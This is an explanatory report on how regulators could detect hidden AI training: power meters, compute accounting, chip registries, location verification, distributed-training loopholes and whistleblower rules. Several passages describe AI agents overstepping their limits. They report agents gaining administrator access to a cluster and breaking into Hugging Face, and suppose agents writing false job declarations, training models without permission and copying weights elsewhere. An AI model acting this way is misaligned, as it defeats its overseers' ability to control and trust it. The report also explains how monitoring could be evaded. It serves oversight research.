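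The hiding strategy that escaped detection most often needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model. Another version needed 267% more, and the test still caught every run within six hours. With 93% more compute, the 17-day run on 10,000 H100s described earlier would take about 33 days, and at $2.50 per chip-hour its cost would rise from roughly $10 million to $20 million. That might deter a company, but a government with a secret project could well pay it. The 93% figure is uncertain because it comes from a model with 30 million parameters trained on one chip.

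The tracker covers only training in which the chips work in step, so it may miss some forms of distributed training. Batteries that smooth a building's load could also hide the rhythm, and some operators may install them to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors could place a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose inspectors observe 10,000 runs, ten of which are hidden training. At an 87% detection rate, they catch 8.7 of the ten on average. A 0.1% false-alarm rate among the other 9,990 runs produces about ten false alarms, so slightly under half of the roughly 19 alarms are correct.

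The true share of alarms that are correct could be lower. In 2,000 simulated training-free runs, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.44%. At 0.44%, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

Even then, inspectors would have about 50 cases to investigate out of 10,000, which seems manageable if an alarm leads to questions instead of an automatic shutdown. A second test would help a lot if it made different mistakes from the first. If it caught 90% of real training and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about eight of the original 19 alarms would remain, and nearly all of them would be correct.

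In practice, false alarms would probably be spread unevenly, because the tracker detects a repeating schedule, which some innocent work also produces. A company that runs a large batch of model evaluations in step could trigger it every day, and so could a chip's power-management system. Inspectors could learn to recognise these patterns at each site, but an operator who knew which patterns they ignored could try to imitate one.

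### Measuring closer to the chips

A sensor near a chip picks up much more detail than a meter for the whole building. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second, recording 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The training step that updates a model's weights was particularly easy to recognise.

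*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead uses measurements that the chips report about themselves. Of its 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised as inference or non-AI work.

| Where the measurement is taken | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's own counters | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Power cable of one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% of training caught for three of four strategies |
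| Building's power supply (simulated) | At least 96% of runs caught | At least 87% caught over a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the three studies used different workloads and disguises. Still, the chip's own counters look like the weakest basis for enforcement. Detection based on them lost the most accuracy when workloads were disguised, and an operator who controls the chip's software might also falsify the readings.

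Chip-level sensors are difficult to deploy at a large site because it would need thousands of them. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's test reduced the chip's training speed by 28% to 69%. More realistic test data is starting to appear. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a dataset of electrical measurements from an H200, with periods of training hidden inside declared inference.

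Inspectors could also make classification easier by changing the network. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests allowing fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips, but only a slow connection to the outside. Running a 100-billion-weight model, 128 H100s could produce at most about 256,000 tokens a second, or roughly one megabyte of text. Even over a connection ten times as fast as that output requires, sending one 200-gigabyte set of training updates would take more than five hours, whereas ordinary training sends a set about once a second. The limit would block ordinary large runs without anyone reading the operator's code, but small models could still train inside each group.

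### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

A compute threshold depends on how many operations ran, which is harder to measure than whether training took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, among the operations measured on an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive used about 25 times as much energy as the least, depending mostly on the number format. Energy use alone is therefore a poor guide to compute, because the same amount of energy could run very different numbers of operations.

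Suppose an inspector has confirmed that the operator's declared work took place. The table below shows how much extra work could have run on the same chip without making the power draw look too high. Each row adds a condition to the ones above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 |
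| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads already measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. The figures are worst cases, but in a test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The second row also requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to check this independently. Without such a check, the figure stays at about 1.

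Even if the best-case figure of 0.059 held for 20,000 H100s, which nobody has shown, the hidden work could reach 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, well above the EU threshold. A power meter is therefore much better at showing that a large training run is under way than at measuring its size.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the operator declares every job, including its code, data and results, and the inspector checks whether the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were active. Any large amount of unaccounted time suggests undeclared work.

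*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to compare declared work with actual use. Inspectors can calculate how many chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed, estimate the number of operations from power readings, or check that each period's power and network patterns match the declared job.

Counting chip-hours is the simplest method, but the result depends on the assumed efficiency. The 120-billion-parameter model took 9.36 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, which requires about 6.6 million H100 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed but only 5.3 million at 50%. If inspectors assume 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, the operator has 1.3 million spare chip-hours, enough for a hidden run of 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors assume 50% and an honest operator reaches only 40%, the operator can't account for a fifth of its chip-hours.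 Baker and colleagues would set the assumed efficiency high and help honest operators reach it. That seems the better way to err, although competitors may not want to share engineering advice.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could also declare fake jobs to conceal real ones, so inspectors need to check that the declared work happened. During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the weights. An inspector can choose two consecutive snapshots at random, load the first, repeat the declared steps and see whether the result closely matches the second.

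This requires a machine that both sides trust. The inspector must be sure nobody has tampered with it, and the operator must be sure its own weights and data can't leave. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that the inspector supplies and runs while the operator controls what goes in and out. No such clusters exist yet for this purpose.

The smaller the deception an inspector wants to catch, the more of the training run they have to re-run. If the operator faked 5% of a run's 10,000 segments, re-running 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. For the 120-billion-parameter model, re-running those 60 segments would take 64 H100s about 26 days.

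| Share of segments faked | Segments to re-run for a 95% chance | Share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 | 0.6% |
| 1% | About 300 | 3% |
| 0.1% | About 2,600 | 26% |

Catching small deceptions by sampling requires re-running more segments than catching large ones. Sampling also works only if re-running a faked segment exposes it, and an operator might construct snapshots that pass without having done the declared training. Baker and colleagues describe several defences, such as requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, or checking that each snapshot has memorised the data it was just trained on. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent.

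### Six layers of verification

No single method covers everything, so Baker and colleagues combine several methods into six largely independent layers. Each layer has to check that declared work is described accurately and follows the rules, that known data centres do no large undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chip security has often failed |
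| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Encryption, and links that are hard to tap |
| External sensors, with re-running | Power and other physical signals compared with declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

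Several layers should catch more violations than one, because a violator would have to defeat all of them. If three layers each caught 70% of violations and failed independently, together they would catch about 97%. In practice they may fail together, because the last three layers all depend on people knowing what happened, and automation reduces the number who do. OpenAI credited 287 contributors at the company for GPT-4, its 2023 model, but a future project might need far fewer.

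The technical layers are less ready than the staff-based ones. For example, a network tap carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantially more research. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion, but argue that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology.

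### When an AI runs the work

Workload classification depends on telling training from inference, and reinforcement learning mixes the two. In the earlier post-training example, 57% of the compute went on generating attempts, which a classifier could correctly label as inference. The other 43% should still be detectable as training if those chips train in a steady rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker detected every training run even when training made up only a fifth of the load, but nobody has tried it on reinforcement learning.

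Inspectors also can't determine from an alarm of this kind what the generated text was for, because attempts that feed a training run look much like answers for customers. They would need records or a network tap to trace whether the outputs became training data.

Reinforcement learning makes re-running harder too. A developer can't shuffle the training data in advance, because the model creates the data as it learns, so inspectors lose one of their best defences against faked snapshots. They would have to check how the model generated the data as well as how it trained on it.

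Small experiments are harder to detect. A 64-chip experiment uses 0.3% of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, so the cluster could run more than 300 at once, each with its own pattern of power use. The building's meter would show only their combined use, which would obscure the individual patterns. The tracker is designed to ignore small training runs in the background, and Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

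Compute accounting handles these experiments better because it adds up their compute. If the developer declared none of the thousand experiments in the earlier example, the accounts would have an obvious gap of about 700,000 chip-hours. Inspectors could then re-run a sample. The accounts would still show only how much compute the experiments used, not which results an AI system carried into the next model.

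If an agent launches the jobs, it may also write the declarations. An honest company could then submit false records without knowing it, and staff who believed them would pass an interview. Checking the agent's logs against each other wouldn't help much, so inspectors need evidence that the agent couldn't have written.

### Evidence outside the operator's control

| Evidence | What an operator or agent could still influence |
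|---|---|
| Declarations and job logs | Everything in them |
| Chip's own counters | The readings, if it controls the chip's software |
| Re-running on a trusted machine | The code, data and snapshots it submits |
| Sealed network tap | The contents, through encryption |
| Sealed power meter or other external sensor | The work being measured, but not the reading |

Only the last row gives inspectors a record that the operator and its agents can neither write nor edit. That depends on who installs the meter and where its readings go. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, so readings stored on such a cluster would be unreliable. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensors off the internet and having inspectors read them on site.

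When a developer trains in-house, an outside party has to install and seal the meter so that the developer doesn't control it. When a customer rents the machines, the compute provider owns the building and can meter them without relying on the customer or its agent. The provider would still need a reason to care whether 64 chips were training a model, since that is usually legal.

Power meters are most useful against unauthorised training, since the owner would install them willingly. The forty-minute run would barely change the reading on a building's meter, but it would account for most of the power drawn by the eight servers it used. The owner may not need to identify what kind of job is running, because a meter on each rack could show that chips listed as idle were busy, whatever the agent had written in the log. An idle A100 draws between 63 and 96 watts, and a fully loaded one draws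 about 370.

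## Tracking chips and finding training spread over many sites

Power meters only help at data centres that inspectors know about. To find the others, governments would probably do better to track chips from the factory than to search for secret buildings. This is mainly because, as Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, few companies make advanced chips, and many separate sites can increasingly work together as one large data centre.

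### From the factory to the data centre

A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip and where. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal on export controls. Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip.

| Stage | Who could report | What the registry could record |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | The chip's serial number and built-in digital identity |
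| Server assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server |
| Sale and export | Seller | Buyer, destination and date |
| Installation | Data centre | Confirmation that the server arrived, and its address |
| Resale or relocation | Old and new owners | The new owner and address |
| Retirement | Last owner | Evidence of destruction |

A recent American prosecution shows where these records could have helped. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list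 showed the servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

A registry would have required somebody in Malaysia to confirm that the servers had arrived and were running. If each held eight chips, 216 chips would have been missing from one address. But prosecutors also say the smugglers gave manufacturers false documents, so they could have filed a false confirmation too. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says smugglers typically import chips legally through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and ship them on, after which the shell company disappears.

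A registry therefore needs inspectors who count chips. Nvidia did this at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but it gives investigators reason to ask where the chips are. A registry could reveal such a gap within weeks if data centres had to confirm each delivery.

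### How many chips smugglers move

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two methods, one starting with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other with how much sellers in China sell. The alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but about 90% of that total comes from Megaspeed and a case involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro. A Supermicro co-founder charged in March has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

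Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders detect 25% of smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 300,000 by 0.25 would give 1.2 million, but Epoch AI also discounts allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. The available evidence doesn't show whether the true detection rate is nearer 10% or 80%, so the range is more informative than the central estimate.

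Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Prosecutions have also spread beyond the United States, with authorities in Taiwan indicting nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

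Even the low estimate, 290,000 H100s, is far more than enough for a training run. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for 36 runs at California's threshold. But the smuggled chips are divided among many buyers, so no single developer has nearly that much compute.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A regulator could check a registry remotely if each chip could prove where it was. GPS is unsuitable because people can fake its signals and data centre walls often block them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The leading alternative is based on how long signals take to travel.

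A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, according to a draft from the internet standards body IETF (2026), which puts a limit on the distance:

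distance ≤ ½ × 200,000 km/s × round-trip time

The factor of one half accounts for the signal travelling to the chip and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. A chip's reply would take at least 3 milliseconds, or perhaps 8 over an indirect and busy route. An 8-millisecond reply would still put the chip within 800 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

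A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that an operator can add delay but can't make a signal arrive early. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected chip in Kuala Lumpur. Regulators should therefore require owners to show that their chips are in a permitted location, and investigate owners who can't.

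Using several landmarks narrows the area. In tests reported in the same paper, the method placed one Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres and an older V100 within 270 kilometres of their declared sites. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to identify the building an inspector should visit.

The method's main weakness is that somebody could extract the secret key from a chip, which would let a computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Fingerprinting recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

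*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, estimates that a software-only system for delay-based checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

Nvidia already has a related tool called Fleet Intelligence, which monitors more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million, so the tool probably covers a very small share. Nvidia has not said when the requirement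 will take effect or exactly how it will verify locations (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). It has not announced penalties either (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

### Expiring licences and limits on links

Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop anyone from using it. A chip with a time-limited operating licence would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed the licence. If the 216 chips in the California case had each held a fresh 90-day licence, they would have stopped working when it expired, even if nobody ever found them, but they could have performed about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP by then.

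A licence could also allow a fixed amount of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block counts down an allowance and can shut off essential circuits. The blocks would need fewer than 40,000 transistors each and together take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts one guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the chip. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but the whole system would fail if an attacker defeated that one processor.

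Whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's chips. Few governments would accept that from a rival, so licences seem more likely to work within one country or under a treaty with shared control.

Limits on links would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Inspectors could impose the same restriction through a data centre's cables, but a limit built into the chip would be harder to remove after an inspection.

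| Control | Readiness in late 2026 | Time to deploy | Effect on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Needs law and staff more than new technology | Mostly depends on governments | Covers chips that owners declare or inspectors find |
| Location by signal delay | H100 prototype, commercial tool for related checks | Months for software, longer for wide use | Possible on some chips if owners install it |
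| Operating licences | Designs without working prototypes | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread | Little on most chips |
| Link limits in the chip | Proposed | Years, because it needs new chips or secure firmware | Little, though inspectors can restrict cables |

### Chips already in use

New controls can be added to older chips only if the hardware supports them and the owner cooperates. Fleet Intelligence works on the H100 generation but, according to TecnoAndroid, can cryptographically prove a chip's identity only on the two newer generations. A manufacturer could release an update for older chips, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

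Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a secure processor beside existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Someone would have to attach the processor to each chip, so it would suit declared data centres better than hidden ones.

The share of old chips should fall quickly. According to Epoch AI, sales of AI computing capacity double every nine months, or grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the total capacity in use grows at the same rate and every chip sold from today is trackable, today's chips will make up 40% of it in a year and 16% in two.

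The number of untracked chips will fall much more slowly than their share of the total, because people can use them until they wear out or stop being worth the electricity. Whether these chips can supply enough compute to cross a fixed threshold depends on their number, not their share. At the same growth rate, waiting three years to introduce trackable chips would multiply the untracked stock by about sixteen.

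### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips exported from the United States. As introduced in 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification before anyone exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The requirement would therefore not apply to a chip already abroad while it stayed with its owner. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

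The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

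Eastland describes the expected requirement as location tracking or "inventory monitoring". Inventory monitoring could be much weaker, depending on how the Commerce Department writes the rules, because a company might be able to count its own chips instead of verifying each chip's location. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia's own tool weakens that objection, although nobody has shown publicly that it works against a determined smuggler.

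The act deals with exports, so it would add little oversight of American developers that train models in American data centres. A domestic registry would need separate legislation.

### Training without one large cluster

Distributed training spreads one training run across machines at separate sites. Ordinary training would need very fast links between the sites, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites exchange and combine compressed updates. Google's DiLoCo is the best-known example.

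Rahman, who works at MIRI, tests whether a developer could use such methods to break a compute limit without operating any cluster large enough to require registration. The registration limit comes from a treaty proposal by his colleagues, which would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The proposal would also ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, and would allow training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, but with monitoring.

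The simulation assumes that each site has an internet connection of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than data-centre links, and that a run can last about two years. It then makes two deductions from the number of operations performed, C:

C_local = η × C

C_quality = χ × C_local

The efficiency factor, η, is the share of the work that remains useful after the losses from training at separate sites. These losses occur because the copies drift apart between exchanges, compression makes the updates slightly inaccurate, and combining many different copies loses some of what each has learned. C_local is therefore the amount of single-site training that would achieve the same result.

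The quality adjustment, χ, accounts for a poor balance between model size and training data. Small sites have limited memory, so a developer may have to train a small model on far more text than is ideal. A larger model trained on less text could perform just as well with less compute. C_quality is the compute a single site would need to match the finished model's quality using the best balance.

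| Threshold | η | χ | What the model is worth, in FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (treaty proposal) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ (California, New York) | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The costs cover hardware but not electricity, buildings or staff. In the most expensive case, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The efficiency loss reduces this to the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP at one site, and the quality adjustment reduces it further to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

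### How far the simulation supports the claim

Rahman concludes that distributed training could get around every existing or proposed compute threshold. The evidence is strongest for the treaty proposal. The largest published distributed run, which trained a model called Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be only about twice as large. It would cost $1.6 million, which many companies could afford.

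A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 20 times as large as Covenant-72B, and one of 10²⁶ about 200 times. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the largest case has thousands of sites, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty at that scale. The estimates could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, since Covenant-72B did better than some of the simulation's original assumptions. Given this uncertainty, the $3.8 billion figure is best read as "billions of dollars".

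The two-year limit also makes evasion look cheaper than it would be today. Rahman chose it for a world where a treaty had greatly slowed AI progress. He calculates that at today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months would fall behind one that started later with better chips and methods. Doing the same work in that time takes more than five times as much hardware, which raises the cost from $31 million to about $170 million before any extra losses from using more sites. The three cases in the table only just pass the thresholds in two years, so Rahman's claim that six-month runs would still pass by wide margins can't be true of them.

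The quality loss makes the largest case poor value. A developer that could rent H100s in one place at $2.50 an hour would pay about $37 million for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 1% of the dispersed version's hardware cost. Rahman notes that developers often prefer a smaller model trained on extra data because it is cheaper to run, so the adjustment is too harsh for modest imbalances. But the imbalance here is much larger, because the model trains on about 51 times the ideal amount of data.

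The comparison with California's SB 53 is misleading because the law doesn't register clusters. Rahman writes that a developer could violate it using $3.8 billion of unmonitored hardware, but a developer could also train in one ordinary data centre and fail to file the required documents. Dispersing the chips would be very expensive and isn't necessary to break the law. The same is true of the EU threshold.

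These laws also count all operations performed, regardless of how useful they are. In the simulated EU case, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run would cross the legal threshold well before it ended. The hardware needed for a violation within two years would therefore cost less than $31 million, even though the full run provides less than 10²⁵ FLOP of useful training.

Rahman has found a serious weakness in a strict future treaty, but no reason to expect dispersed training under current laws. The weakness would grow as training methods improved, because the same hidden hardware could train more capable models.

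### Making dispersed training harder

Rahman's main technical remedy is a chip registry with location verification, which he rates highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Dispersed training wastes compute, so it needs more chips than training at one site, and he estimates that it costs about three times as much at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer would have to obtain those chips without creating a noticeable gap in the registry, though some could be older, unregistered chips.

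Rahman also proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The treaty proposal defines a registrable cluster by its speed alone, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site using them could hold a larger model while staying below the speed limit.

The memory limit would cut the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and the cost of a 10²⁵ run would rise from $31 million to about $46 million. The higher price would not stop a government or a large company, but the extra sites matter more because each one needs equipment, space and people who might report it.

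The registration limit is already low enough to burden ordinary businesses. At the chip speeds used in the November export rule, one server with eight B200 chips equals about 18 H100s, so a company might have to register a single machine. Rahman thinks the memory limit would burden few legitimate users, but his examples include servers with 640 gigabytes, and newer ones have much more. A registry could keep the burden small by having sellers file most of the information and owners only confirm delivery.

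Rahman thinks that slowing down internet connections is impractical, because there are too many customers to check, and that monitoring internet traffic would achieve little. Limits built into chips could work better, but only if they were very strict. Under the limit for groups of 128 chips described earlier, one exchange of updates would take more than five hours uncompressed, but only about two minutes with the 150-fold compression that Rahman assumes. The sites also wouldn't need to exchange updates at every step.

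Sixteen H100s need only about one megabit a second to send out the text they generate. In Rahman's simulation, even a limit of ten megabits a second raises the cost of a dispersed 10²⁵ FLOP training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. This limit would therefore deter dispersed training much more than the memory rule. But it would also hamper services that send images or video, and it would have to cover data leaving through the rest of the server as well as the direct links between chips.

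### When an AI runs the training

Chip tracking works the same way whether a person or an AI runs the training, because both need the same chips. The registry records who has the chips and where, and the time a signal takes to reach them does not depend on who started the job. An AI system could make dispersed training easier to manage by restarting failed machines and moving work between sites. It could also write convincing false paperwork, but somebody would still have to deliver and install the servers.

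When a developer trains in-house, a chip registry would show outsiders how much compute the company has, even if AI agents wrote all its job records. Inspectors could compare that total with the training the company declared. The registry would not show what the chips were doing, so inspectors would also need meters or compute accounting.

Tracking helps less when a customer's agent rents chips from several providers. Every chip could be registered, licensed and in the right building while the agent used them all for a single training run. Only the providers' account records could connect the jobs. The remote-access rule deals with part of this problem, but only for companies from listed countries.

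Tracking chips doesn't help if an agent trains a model without permission on its developer's own cluster, because the chips haven't moved. If the agent copies the weights elsewhere, investigators could use a registry to find out who owns chips that could run them. But the registry would have to list individual chips, because an escaped copy could run on a single server with eight H100s, half the proposed threshold for registering a cluster.

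## Inspection, informants, penalties and shutdown

A gap in a chip registry, an odd power reading or a flagged account gives an enforcer only grounds for suspicion. The enforcer still has to prove that somebody broke a rule, find out who is responsible and stop the training before it finishes. Sensors can help prove the violation, but the rest depends on staff, courts and legal powers.

The law often lets a company keep a failure to itself. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, finds that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would go further by requiring a company to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted,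 that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Without such a law, outsiders may learn of an in-house breach only if an employee tells them.

### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal chip exports. Informants whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds (*Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The Act is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Rahman says that programme has recovered billions of dollars.

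The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, and the House then held it "at the desk", where it awaited action, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records that a House committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April. Eastland names three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in December's defence package, but not this one. If the House doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

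The bill covers exports but not training. Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training runs, but the size of the fines limits any reward based on them. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so an informant would get at most $300,000 per violation, which may not make up for a lost career in a well-paid industry. A smuggler's fine could be hundreds of times larger, but it can't be collected from a shell company that has disappeared.

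Protection from retaliation may matter more than money. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would strengthen such protection nationally, but it has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

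### Whether automation leaves fewer informants

AI-run training probably makes informants a weaker source of evidence, because fewer people know about each run. This is an inference, since nobody has measured how automation affects reporting. Barnett argues similarly that a government today would find it hard to staff a secret research programme with top researchers without anyone noticing. AI that could do the research would remove much of that difficulty.

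The chance that someone reports a breach could depend heavily on the size of the staff. If each person who knows about a breach has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project with GPT-4's 287 contributors has a 94% chance of producing an informant, while a project with 30 people has a 26% chance. To get back to 94%, each of the 30 would have to be about nine times as likely to report. The exact figures mean little because real colleagues influence one another, but a smaller staff needs stronger incentives to report or better protection.

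People still have to buy, install and repair hardware, especially when a run is spread over hundreds of sites, so rewards for informants should remain useful for finding hidden chips. They will help much less when an AI agent trains a model without permission on its developer's own cluster, because there may be no person who knows about it. They also do little against a foreign government, whose staff have good reason to fear talking to another country's officials.

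### Audits and inspections at short notice

An auditor can look for a breach that no employee has noticed. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to Tam, but there is no federal requirement yet.

The most detailed federal proposal is a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan published on 19 November. Assessors would work on site, with access to internal models and staff (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The requirement would apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and had spent at least $5 billion on AI over three years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would be one of the few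 rules written with AI-run training in mind.

Developers would choose these assessors at first, but the Commerce Department would assign them once it had licensed enough. From then on, the assessors would not depend on a company's goodwill, unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in.

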